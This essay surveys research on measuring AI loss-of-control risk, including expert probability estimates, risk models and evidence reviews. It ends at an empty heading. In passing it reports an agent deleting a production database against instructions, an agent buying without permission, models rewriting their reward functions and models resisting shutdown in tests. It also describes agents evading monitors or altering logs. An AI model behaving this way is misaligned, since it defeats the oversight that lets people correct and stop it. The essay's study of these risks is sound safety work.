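# Should the risk of losing control of AI be measured, or only mitigated and governed?

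## What does it mean to measure, mitigate or govern loss of control?

AI researchers and regulators use "loss of control" to describe situations in which AI systems act outside human control, whether briefly or permanently. Nobody has produced a probability for it that informed people accept, and some conclude that companies and governments should therefore give it less weight than other risks in their assessments. Others reply that, even if this is true, developers and governments still have to mitigate and govern the risk.

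Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised the worry about losing control of AI before today's systems existed, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts. Regulators have taken up the risk only recently. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the AI Act, lists loss of control among four systemic risks that developers must assess and mitigate. Yet Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, found no earlier structured review of how good the evidence for the risk is, and developers were required to assess it before there was an agreed way to do so.

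### Degrees of lost control

Official definitions of loss of control differ in scope. The EU Code describes it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this narrower definition so that emergency planning focuses on catastrophes. By contrast, *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control events from public sources, notes that a chatbot getting around a guardrail technically counts as loss of control.

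Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four governance definitions of loss of control. They kept the 12 whose outcomes were concrete enough for their cost to be estimated. They then placed each scenario by severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun), and used these to distinguish three degrees of loss of control.

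A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that wiped a company's production database despite instructions to change nothing. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. In one published scenario, an AI system locks human administrators out of critical infrastructure. Hospitals and ports barely function, and people eventually take the systems offline and recover slowly. *Strict* loss of control causes the most severe harm possible and is permanent; human extinction is the standard example. Eight of the 12 scenarios fell in the bounded class and four in the strict class.

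The boundaries are rough. The line between a deviation and bounded loss, about $1.4 billion of damage, comes from an American assessment of what makes an event nationally important. The same estimate of economic cost also serves as the proxy for both severity and persistence, so the two-dimensional chart is in effect a single scale of cost. The ordering is still useful, because arguments about loss of control often go wrong when one side is thinking of a deleted database and the other of extinction.

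Stix and colleagues don't count deviations as "loss of control", because none of the concrete scenarios in the literature was that small and a minor mishap could hardly have the effect on the European market that the Code requires of a systemic risk. This makes sense for emergency planning, but in a dispute about measurement it has the drawback of excluding events that have actually happened. It seems better to use the term in the wide sense and state the degree each time. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) also arrive at a wide sense, but they start from a definition of control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They point out that people hold control at different levels. A firm whose agent deletes a database has lost control of one task but may still control its business. On this view, AI systems far below superintelligence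 can already cause people to lose some control.

Control can also be lost actively or passively. In *active* loss, AI systems evade or oppose human oversight. In *passive* loss, people hand over important decisions, because their competitors do or because they trust the systems, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) covers both. Uuk and colleagues restrict their review to active loss, as do Bengio and colleagues in their chapter on the subject. This is understandable, since a laboratory can put a model in a test environment and see whether it disables a monitor, whereas passive loss depends on what institutions do over years. But reassuring test results about active loss would not be evidence that passive loss is unlikely.

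### One risk, step by step

Risk management follows a fairly standard sequence, which Bengio and colleagues divide into four connected parts, namely identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, mitigating them, and governing the whole process. An AI agent that writes and edits software inside an AI developer's own codebase can illustrate each part. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists loss of human control over internal infrastructure or the codebase among six losses that a developer would regard as unacceptable.

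*Identifying* the risk means working out how control could be lost. In the systems-thinking method, analysts trace the loop between a controller and the thing it controls, looking for places where it could break. For example, an engineer might approve a harmful change despite having an accurate log of what the agent changed, a stop command might never reach the agent, or the agent might receive the command and carry on regardless. The analysis is done in words, and no step requires a probability.

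*Analysis* means working out how likely the loss is and how bad it would be. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions that must all be met for it to happen: the system is capable of undermining control, it has a propensity to do so, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity. For the coding agent, that means finding out whether it can hide a change from reviewers, whether it ever does so unasked, and what it can reach from the codebase. *Evaluation* then compares the result with a criterion for what is acceptable. If analysis has produced a probability, the criterion can be a number, such as a ceiling on the yearly chance of a serious loss. Otherwise, it must take another form. Many developers use a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which they have promised stronger safeguards.

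*Mitigation*, which many risk standards call treatment, is anything that makes loss of control less likely or less severe. The developer could have a second system monitor the agent, run the agent in isolation, or limit its permissions to what the task needs, as Stix and colleagues recommend. *Governance* means deciding who may halt the agent, who audits the monitoring, whom the developer must tell after an incident, and what the emergency plan is.

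Seen this way, the dispute is about what should happen when analysis can't produce a probability of losing control. Without one, a developer can't tell whether the risk is below a numerical ceiling. But it can still carry out monitoring and emergency plans, so whether those must also wait is a separate question.

### Three things called measuring

People who ask for loss of control to be measured may want different things. One is to *quantify* the risk, which means estimating the probability of harm, such as the chance that the coding agent will damage the codebase beyond repair within a year. Another is to test the model itself. Researchers give the agent an opportunity to insert a hidden flaw and record whether it can (its capability) and how often it does so when nobody has asked it to (its propensity). A third is to test the safeguards, for example by planting 100 flaws in the code and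 counting how many the monitor catches.

None of these results can replace the others. If the monitor catches 95 of the 100 planted flaws, the developer learns how well it detects planted flaws, but not how often the agent will try to insert a flaw. That detection rate will hold in practice only if the agent's own flaws resemble the planted ones. This is a question of external validity, the degree to which a test result holds outside the test.

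The present evidence is weakest in external validity. Uuk and colleagues rated 19 studies of properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, and none had high external validity. They judge loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. They define plausibility as the strength and direction of the evidence and state that it is not a probability, so the rating does not mean that loss of control is unlikely.

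*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) argues that loss of control emerges only when a misaligned motive, a harm-enabling capability and the evasion of monitoring occur together, and that researchers can predict it by testing for these factors. Its predictions have matched cases in contained simulations, but nobody has yet been able to check them against a real case because, as the paper acknowledges, a real event would become fully observable only after containment had failed.

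The evidence for safeguards is not much stronger. Bengio and colleagues find only limited evidence that AI risk management works in the real world, partly because there is little incident reporting and monitoring. Anyone who wants to mitigate loss of control without measuring it can do without a probability of harm, but they still need to find out whether a safeguard such as a monitor works, and that is a kind of measurement.

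### Risk and uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight drew the distinction behind much of this argument in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for hazards whose chances people can calculate or estimate from past frequencies, and "uncertainty" for the rest. A champagne maker knows roughly what share of the bottles will burst and can treat the breakage as an ordinary cost, but someone launching an unprecedented venture has no similar cases to count.

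Fry (2025) brings the same distinction to AI regulation in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*. The traditional formula for risk multiplies the probability of a bad outcome by its impact. It works where regulators can list the outcomes and rank them. Fry's example is European meat inspection, where the hazard is illness and inspectors can test a carcass for *Salmonella*. Fry argues that for some AI systems, neither the harm nor its probability can be known in advance. The AI Act nevertheless sorts systems into tiers of "risk", a word that implies an estimate of probability, without making clear where that estimate comes from. Fry criticizes the Act's tiers in general, but the argument applies with some force to loss of control.

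Later writers use the term *deep uncertainty* for cases where informed people cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes. Loss of control seems to qualify on both counts. Some experts consider the severe scenarios implausible, while others think they are likely enough to deserve attention. Bengio and colleagues attribute this disagreement to different expectations about what future AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and how they will be deployed. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on risk analysis for the most capable AI systems, accepts that nobody can list all the relevant events.

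Anyone can still say "five per cent" and offer a bet at those odds, but Knight's distinction shows that such a figure may have no basis that others must accept. The American standards agency NIST warns in its AI Risk Management Framework that failing to measure a risk does not mean that the risk is either high or low.

### Four positions

The participants disagree about whether the lack of a probability should lower the weight that loss of control gets in an assessment. They also disagree about whether, if it does, a low weight also determines how much anyone should do about the risk.

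One camp would quantify loss of control like any other risk. *Dark Speculation* proposes that analysts write detailed disaster scenarios and then put numbers on them, much as firms already do for events they have never experienced, such as a dirty bomb in a city. The advantage is that loss of control could then be compared with other dangers on the same scale. The weakness is that the list of scenarios is admittedly incomplete, so any total leaves out disasters nobody imagined.

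A second view is that the risk deserves less weight and little action. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) could support this view. It ranks "observable" risks, such as job losses, bias and the concentration of market power, above "speculative" ones, and argues that the speculative ones dominate the debate without empirical support. Using this ranking to justify neglecting the lower risks requires a further premise, such as that effort spent on them reduces the effort available for the higher ones. Neglect can also happen without any argument. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a company policy that calls for considering "speculative risks" but omits loss of control without justification.

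A third view gives a poorly evidenced risk less weight but still calls for action. A regulator dividing its budget may rank such a risk below a well-evidenced one, while the developer still owes precautions and the government still owes oversight. Uuk and colleagues are close to this view. They want regulators to keep their attention in proportion and not draw resources away from risks with stronger evidence, but they also hold that weak evidence does not justify inaction when the harm may be irreversible.

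The fourth position describes the risk in words and test results and puts no probability on it, so there is no need to decide whether to discount the risk for lacking a number. The hazard analysis of the coding agent took this form, as does the plausibility scale of Uuk and colleagues, who can therefore hold both this position and the previous one. Stix and colleagues also give no numerical estimate. They argue that society will very probably face a threat of loss of control sooner or later, and they recommend safeguards that can start without a figure. But a regulator with money for one more team of inspectors then has no common unit for comparing "weakly plausible" extinction with a well-documented fraud. Fry would answer that the common unit was always partly an illusion, since multiplying probability by impact also forces very different harms, such as poverty and biodiversity loss, onto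 one scale.

The word "speculative" fits some degrees of loss better than others. Deviations have already happened. Besides the deleted database, Stix and colleagues cite a shopping task in which OpenAI's agent Operator was told to find the cheapest option and bought it without asking. Further incidents followed in 2026. Systematic reporting would make it possible to count these events, as the champagne maker counts burst bottles. Bounded loss still existed only in scenarios when Stix and colleagues wrote in 2025, though these were detailed enough for their costs to be estimated. There can be no record of past cases of strict loss, since nobody would be in a position to keep one. Stix and colleagues think that some deviations may be early warnings, while Bengio and colleagues find it unclear whether today's misbehaviour foreshadows anything worse.

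## Can loss of control be given a probability?

In September 2026, several people in the field gave probabilities for a disaster caused by AI. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but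 added that "nobody knows how to estimate it". The question for risk assessment is whether any method can justify such a number to people who don't already share it.

### The case against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no method can produce a probability reliable enough for governments to act on. In their view, governments owe people an explanation when they restrict freedom based on a probability. They consider induction, deduction and personal judgement as ways to justify the estimate, and reject all three. They do not object to forecasting as research, or to companies using forecasts privately.

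Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident by induction from the record of similar drivers, called a reference class. Choosing the class takes some judgement, but for cars the choice might change the estimate by about 20%, which insurers can tolerate. For extinction through AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these provides evidence about whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

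Deducing a probability requires a reliable theory. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to the frequency of large ones, and physics gives the energy at which dust would ruin agriculture worldwide, even though nobody has recorded an asteroid destroying a civilisation. AI has no comparable theory. Even good data may not be enough, as the pseudonymous blogger titotal shows in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. The death tolls of over 13,000 terrorist attacks follow a clear statistical pattern, and extending it to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism within 50 years. But the data cover three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covers another seven, so a slight departure from the pattern could make the probability a thousand times smaller.

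That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster's good track record doesn't help here either, because scoring hardly penalises people who overstate the probability of rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G. F always states the true probability. G does the same unless it is below 1%, in which case G says 1%. They calculate that each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts before F could be expected to score better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

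These totals depend on the set-up, in which F and G forecast different events and only about one event in a hundred is rare enough for their answers to differ. A list of only rare events would be a much sharper test. If 300 events each had a true chance of 1 in 10,000, G, forecasting 1% for each, would expect three to happen and would most likely see none. If 1% were right, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none. The shortage of comparable cases, which is the missing reference class again, is therefore a bigger difficulty than the scoring.

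The strength of this objection depends on the degree of loss. It seems right for strict loss, which is permanent, but it is much weaker for deviations, because companies can project next year's rate from past counts, at least while the systems and their uses stay similar. Bounded loss falls in between. Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about existential risk, and they accept forecasts of AI milestones because forecasters can build a track record on them. Their argument therefore doesn't rule out estimating the milder forms of loss of control.

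### A reply from the forecasters

An employee of Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, wrote a reply defending probabilities even for unprecedented events, partly because people interpret phrases such as "very unlikely" in very different ways. An intelligence analyst documented this problem decades ago by asking 23 NATO officers to translate such phrases into percentages.

In September, the AI researcher Paul Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. One reader could take that phrase to mean 1% and another 30%. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is easier to disagree with, although there is no sign that it rests on better evidence. Numbers also lose some of their clarity once they reach policymakers. Narayanan and Kapoor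 recall that Lina Khan, then head of the American consumer protection agency, bewildered experts by counting herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of AI doom at only 15%.

Another argument for using numbers is that people who give them have to show what would change their minds. In the reply's example, a sceptic puts existential risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise that to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already amounts to one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's starting figure. The error doesn't weaken the argument, since nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had only said "negligible" and "more worried".

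The reply also argues that following a forecast over time is useful. The Metaculus community gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 34% chance in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while press commentary was divided. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is good evidence that a crowd can turn scattered information into a usable probability, but the question was settled in under three months and wars have many precedents. A forecaster who keeps getting AI milestones right deserves some trust about the pace of progress. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this skill extends to predicting what happens after people lose control of an AI system, and the Ukraine forecast doesn't show whether it does.

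The reply is stronger against their own policy views. They write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is also a judgement about an unprecedented future, though without a number. If the evidence is too thin for anyone else's estimate, it is too thin for this claim as well. They defend their view by saying that whoever wants to restrict people's freedom bears the burden of proof. That may be a sound political principle, but it gives no reason to think the risk is low.

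### How far the estimates differ

The best-known attempt to resolve the disagreement between forecasters was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. From June to October 2022, specialists in various risks and "superforecasters", people with a strong record on short-range questions, tried to persuade one another. They had financial incentives, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the probability of AI causing human extinction before 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The AI experts also differed among themselves, with a quarter saying 12% or more and a quarter saying 0.25% or less. The institute then recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI for a follow-up study. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that much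 of their disagreement came from differences in worldview that go well beyond AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys LEAP, a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026, it asked the panel about catastrophes under slow and rapid AI progress, and it published the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The research group AI Impacts collected answers for its latest survey of AI researchers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts see one another's reasons between rounds and may revise their answers.

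| Panel | Outcome | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Experts 12%, superforecasters 2.1% (medians) |
| AI Impacts survey, 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Researchers 10% (median) |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities within five years, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion lost | Experts 21.5% (mean) |
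| LEAP, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Experts 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress (medians) |
| LEAP, 2026 | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion, by 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% (medians) |

Much of the variation in the table comes from the outcomes, which range from 50 deaths to the end of humanity. For the smallest outcome, the superforecasters' probabilities are no lower than the experts'. The groups seem to disagree mainly about how far a disaster would go before people stopped it, and LEAP's participants gave reasons of this kind in their written comments.

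None of the questions is specifically about loss of control. A terrorist who used AI to start a pandemic could cause the catastrophe in the LEAP question while the AI did exactly what its user wanted. People could also lose control permanently without anyone dying. The AI Impacts question comes closest because it includes disempowerment, but it doesn't cover bounded losses.

The medians also do not show how widely the answers vary. In an earlier AI Impacts survey, the middle 90% of 1,321 researchers gave answers between 0% and 70%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts explained only about half of the variation in LEAP forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty explained the rest.

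Survey estimates also depend on who answers. Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer to a similar question at a public event at Harvard was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% in the earlier survey of researchers. The audience had chosen to attend, but the wording and date also differed, so selection may not explain the whole gap.

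The format of the question can have an even larger effect. titotal points to a test that accompanied the 2022 tournament. When members of the public answered in percentages, their median estimate for extinction through AI was 2%. When the organisers asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples such as being killed by lightning, the median was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. The test didn't include the experts, who may be less suggestible.

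Agreement among forecasters would not necessarily make their estimates more accurate. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question and obtained a mean of 10.2%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. Most models named loss of control as the main cause. The models had presumably learned from much of the same writing about AI, so their agreement adds little evidence. Human experts who read the same papers and talk to one another have the same problem to a lesser degree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that even people who know AI systems well have no track record of predicting artificial general intelligence, which makes it hard to tell whose estimates deserve more weight.

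### Calculating instead of asking

An analyst might break loss of control into steps and estimate the probability of each, rather than estimate the whole probability directly. Suppose that the coding agent from the earlier example can do lasting damage only if a monitor, a human reviewer and an automatic shutdown all fail. If the three fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their separate chances. That product is 0.000001 if each fails with probability 0.01, and 0.027 if each fails with probability 0.3, so a 30-fold uncertainty about each barrier becomes a 27,000-fold uncertainty about the three together.

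Independence matters just as much. If three barriers each fail with probability 0.1, and fail independently, the probability that all three fail is 0.001. But their failures could share a cause, perhaps because the monitor, the reviewer and the shutdown all rely on an activity log that the agent can alter. If a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a shared cause that defeats all three, that cause has a probability of 0.01. The remaining failures, at 0.09 each, coincide with a probability of about 0.0007 if they are independent. The total is about 0.011, roughly eleven times the first figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. A fourth barrier that used the same log would only reduce the total to about 0.010.

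Even experienced forecasters can go wrong by neglecting such links. In 2015 Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each of several stages. titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was to ignore the connection between stages, since a candidate who gets through one is in better shape for the next. This made Trump's nomination look too unlikely, just as assuming that barriers are independent makes it look too unlikely that all of them will fail when their weaknesses overlap.

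A June 2026 preprint applies this kind of arithmetic to the loss of human control over advanced AI by 2070, which it places at the knot of a bowtie diagram. The left side shows six threats: AI that rapidly improves itself, power-seeking, deceptive alignment (a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims), values that people can no longer correct, a disabled off switch, and malicious misuse. Two or three barriers stand between each threat and the knot. The right side shows six consequences, from collapsing infrastructure to extinction, with further barriers in front of them. The preprint uses a fault tree to calculate the probability of losing control from the left side, and an event tree to follow the consequences on the right.

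For each threat, the model multiplies a starting probability by the chance that every barrier fails. Deceptive alignment starts at 0.20. Training meant to keep the AI correctable fails with probability 0.6, monitoring with 0.5 and other alignment techniques with 0.45, so the product is 0.027. The other five threats contribute between 0.015 and 0.025 each, and the model adds all six. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeats the sum 1,000 times, each time drawing every input at random from a range around its central value. The median result is 12.8%, and nine out of ten runs fall between 11.3% and 14.4%.

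This range greatly understates the uncertainty about loss of control. The simulation draws each input separately, so a high value for one tends to cancel a low value for another. In the preprint's sensitivity test, setting only the six starting probabilities to their low ends gives 8.2%, and setting them to their high ends gives 17.9%. Doing the same with every input gives about 4% and 30%. The assumption that barriers fail independently matters even more. If the central values stay the same but the barriers against each threat fail together as often as those values allow, the result rises to about 38%. Some joint failure is likely, since a model that could fool its trainers would presumably also have a better chance of getting past the monitor.

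The inputs are weak too. The 60% failure rate for containment is based on a discussion of role-playing experiments in which one person, playing an AI, tried to talk a guard into letting it out. According to the notes to the preprint's table, the figures for several other barriers are not stated in any source. The 18% starting probability for power-seeking comes partly from AI researchers' 5% estimate for extinction, so the model's agreement with expert surveys is not independent confirmation. About a fifth of the total comes from malicious misuse, although the preprint describes this as the weaponisation of an aligned AI, which need not involve any loss of control.

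The preprint is also too reassuring about what would follow a loss of control. It reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a ten-point scale if people lose control, and infers that mitigation usually works. But its formula multiplies each consequence by the 12.8% chance of losing control, even though the figure is supposed to assume that control has been lost. Without that step, the central values add up to about 14, which is off the scale because the model sums the scores of six consequences. The low score is therefore weak evidence that the barriers would limit the damage.

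Better methods of questioning experts might improve the inputs. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), participants in a workshop thought that some superforecasters could match specialists on certain estimates, but it remains open whether superforecasters can usefully supply the numbers a risk model needs. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) collected such numbers for cybercrime, which offers plenty of real attacks to learn from and much more evidence than loss of control, but it still cautions that all the experts might be far from the true value.

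*Dark Speculation* addresses a different problem, which is that some disasters are missing from everyone's diagram. It divides events into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined, and proposes a routine for shrinking the last group. An agency writes a detailed account of one disaster, including the points at which somebody could have prevented it. Insurance underwriters, working separately from the writers, estimate how often such an event would happen and what it would cost. They also update their estimates for events that actually occur. The agency combines the figures for real and imagined events, publishes them with the story, and begins another story.

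The combination multiplies frequency by average loss. If the underwriters estimate that a scenario has a 1 in 500 chance of happening each year and would cause a $50 billion loss, it adds $100 million to the expected annual loss. An analyst who had only a 30% chance of thinking of the scenario would leave out $70 million of that on average. The paper shows more generally that analysts who skip the exercise underestimate the risk relative to those who carry it out.

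That result is only as reliable as the underwriters' estimates. The paper concedes that estimates of imagined losses aren't checked against real ones, but it models the errors as random noise that averages out to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about errors that all forecasters share, which don't average out. The dirty-bomb exercise that the proposal draws on is also only a partial precedent. American insurers were asked what they would lose if the bomb went off at a particular corner in Atlanta, but not how likely that was. *Dark Speculation* would have underwriters estimate the likelihood too, which is harder. Since the exact story has almost no chance of coming true, they would have to judge a wider class of similar events. Somebody would have to decide how wide to make that class, which brings back the reference class problem.

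### What the numbers can be used for

These weaknesses affect comparisons between estimates less than the estimates themselves. The median LEAP expert thought rapid AI progress would raise the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 from 2% to 10%. If forecasters exaggerate both figures by the same factor, the fivefold ratio is unaffected. A government that believed neither percentage could still reasonably treat the ratio as a sign that experts consider the speed of progress important.

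Repeating a question is also informative. The Forecasting Research Institute found in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) that within nine months its panel had raised its expectations of AI's impact. Such a shift is a reason to review existing plans, though the danger itself may have changed by more or less than the panel's expectations.

A calculation can also show where to look for weaknesses. In the coding agent example, the shared log dominates the result across a wide range of assumed failure rates, so the developer learns to separate the existing barriers before adding another. The bowtie model could do the same if its users treated the percentages as trial values. Its ranking of safeguards calls for more caution, because it partly reflects how wide a range the modellers gave each input and how many inputs they varied together.

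Nobody can yet use these estimates to show that the risk is below a fixed limit. Suppose a regulator accepted at most a 1% chance of extinction through AI by 2100. The superforecasters' median from 2022 is below that limit and the AI experts' median is above it, and the regulator would have no available test to decide which to use. For the same reason, multiplying one of these estimates by the number of lives at stake and ranking the result beside road deaths or fraud would give a false impression of precision. A wide range of estimates can still be enough for a decision if the same choice is best at every value in the range.

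Even an accurate forecast could be misread, because it usually includes a guess about what people will do. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of asteroids. If astronomers were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but cancelling the deflection programme for that reason would be a mistake. A low probability of losing control of AI may likewise depend on safeguards that forecasters expect developers and governments to put in place.

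## What can be measured without a probability?

Researchers who cannot put a probability on losing control of AI can still look for the conditions that would make it possible. They can test whether a model deceives people or copies itself to another machine, and count how often it goes beyond its instructions. How useful these results are depends on whether the tests measure the right thing and whether models behave the same way in real use.

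### Rating the evidence

Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for loss of control, not the risk itself. They took eight properties, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, from the main accounts of how AI systems could escape control. They then chose 19 studies of these properties from searches that ended in August 2025. Some studies cover more than one property, so there were 25 pairs of a study and a property to assess.

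Three of the authors separately scored each pair on three kinds of validity. *Construct validity* is whether the test measures the property. A model may recognise a test question only because it saw the question in training, in which case the test measures memory rather than awareness of being tested. *Content validity* is whether the test covers the whole property. Persuading cooperative volunteers under time pressure is only a small part of persuasion. *External validity* is whether the result would hold in real use. They chose between "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient", and the majority decided each score.

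Uuk and colleagues then used fixed rules to turn the scores into judgments. If any of a study's three scores is "insufficient", its evidence is "speculative". If none is "insufficient" and at least two are "reasonable", the study makes the property "highly plausible" or "highly implausible", depending on what it found. Any other study makes the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible". Similar rules combine the studies of each property, and if roughly equal numbers of weak results point in opposite directions, the combined judgment is "speculative". They also worked out how much each judgment would change if the scorers had been stricter or more lenient.

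| Property | Meaning | Judgment | Range with stricter or more lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and acting without supervision | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Copying itself to other machines and running there | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
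| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in the way training rewards it | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and what situation it is in | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
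| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs in pursuit of a goal | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

The evidence on reward hacking shows why so many judgments ended up in the middle. Denison and colleagues, in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), trained models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to game. In less than 1% of trials in new environments, the models rewrote their own reward functions, which nobody had trained them to do. Further training did not eliminate the behaviour. This is good evidence that a model can generalise from small cheats to large ones, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce the same result.

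The evidence on self-preservation has a similar weakness. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues put 16 models into simulated crises, and models resisted being shut down. But they could preserve their goal only by taking a harmful action, so they may simply have been solving the problem they were given.

All three scorers agreed on 60% of the 75 individual scores, and two of them agreed on all but one of the rest. A standard statistic that corrects for chance agreement gives only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement. That figure is low partly because nearly four-fifths of the ratings were "proceed with caution", which makes chance agreement very likely. A statistic designed for such lopsided ratings gives 0.67. The scorers could also see AI-written critiques of the studies, so their judgments were not entirely independent. A bigger limitation is that most of the scores are the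 same, so the scale does little to separate stronger studies from weaker ones.

### Why "weakly plausible" is not a probability

Uuk and colleagues call loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible" because none of the eight properties was rated more plausible than that. They did not combine the eight into a single estimate. In the theoretical accounts, the properties are necessary for loss of control, but nobody knows whether a system with all eight would escape control, or how the properties would reinforce one another.

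The label rates only the evidence, so it can stay low however dangerous a model is. If a model would certainly resist shutdown but researchers had tested it only in contrived crises, self-preservation would still be rated just "weakly plausible". A better test could raise the rating to "highly plausible" without the model becoming any more dangerous. A regulator can therefore use the ratings to decide what to test next, but can't multiply them by the number of people at risk.

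The choice of studies could also have distorted the result. Uuk and colleagues gave priority to influential work, and striking demonstrations of misbehaviour attract more attention than experiments that find none. This should have made loss of control look better supported than it is, yet the verdict was only "weakly plausible".

External validity was the most consistent weakness. Of the 25 pairs, 24 scored "proceed with caution" and one scored "insufficient". Uuk and colleagues suggest that responsible research on the most dangerous properties may never score high. A fully realistic test of autonomous replication would give a model a real chance to spread to computers that its developers don't control, so no responsible laboratory would run one. If this is right, realistic evidence is lacking partly because people can't safely collect it, and we can infer little from its absence about what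 models can do.

Limits on how realistic tests can be would not necessarily keep the verdict at "weakly plausible" permanently. Under the scoring rules, a study with reasonable construct and content validity can support "highly plausible" even if its external validity only merits caution. Careful laboratory work could therefore still strengthen the case. But if the only safe test is so artificial that its external validity is "insufficient", even a striking positive result counts as "speculative", the same label as for a badly designed study that found nothing. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge this loss of information and ask readers to look at the direction of speculative findings as well.

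Uuk and colleagues argue that regulators comparing different kinds of risk should adjust the evidence they expect to the structure of each one. Harms with simple causes are easier to document, so a single standard of evidence will tend to favour them even when loss of control is just as dangerous. This seems fair, but a lower standard could also keep a mistaken worry from ever being dropped. Regulators could guard against that by stating in advance which results would lower their concern. The rating scale allows for such results, since the strongest study in the review counted against one of the eight properties, situational awareness.

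The review leaves out passive loss of control and covers only models from mid-2025 or earlier, which Uuk and colleagues describe as one generation behind the most capable systems. They therefore treat their findings as a baseline for monitoring, not as an upper limit on the risk.

### Combining tests into a score

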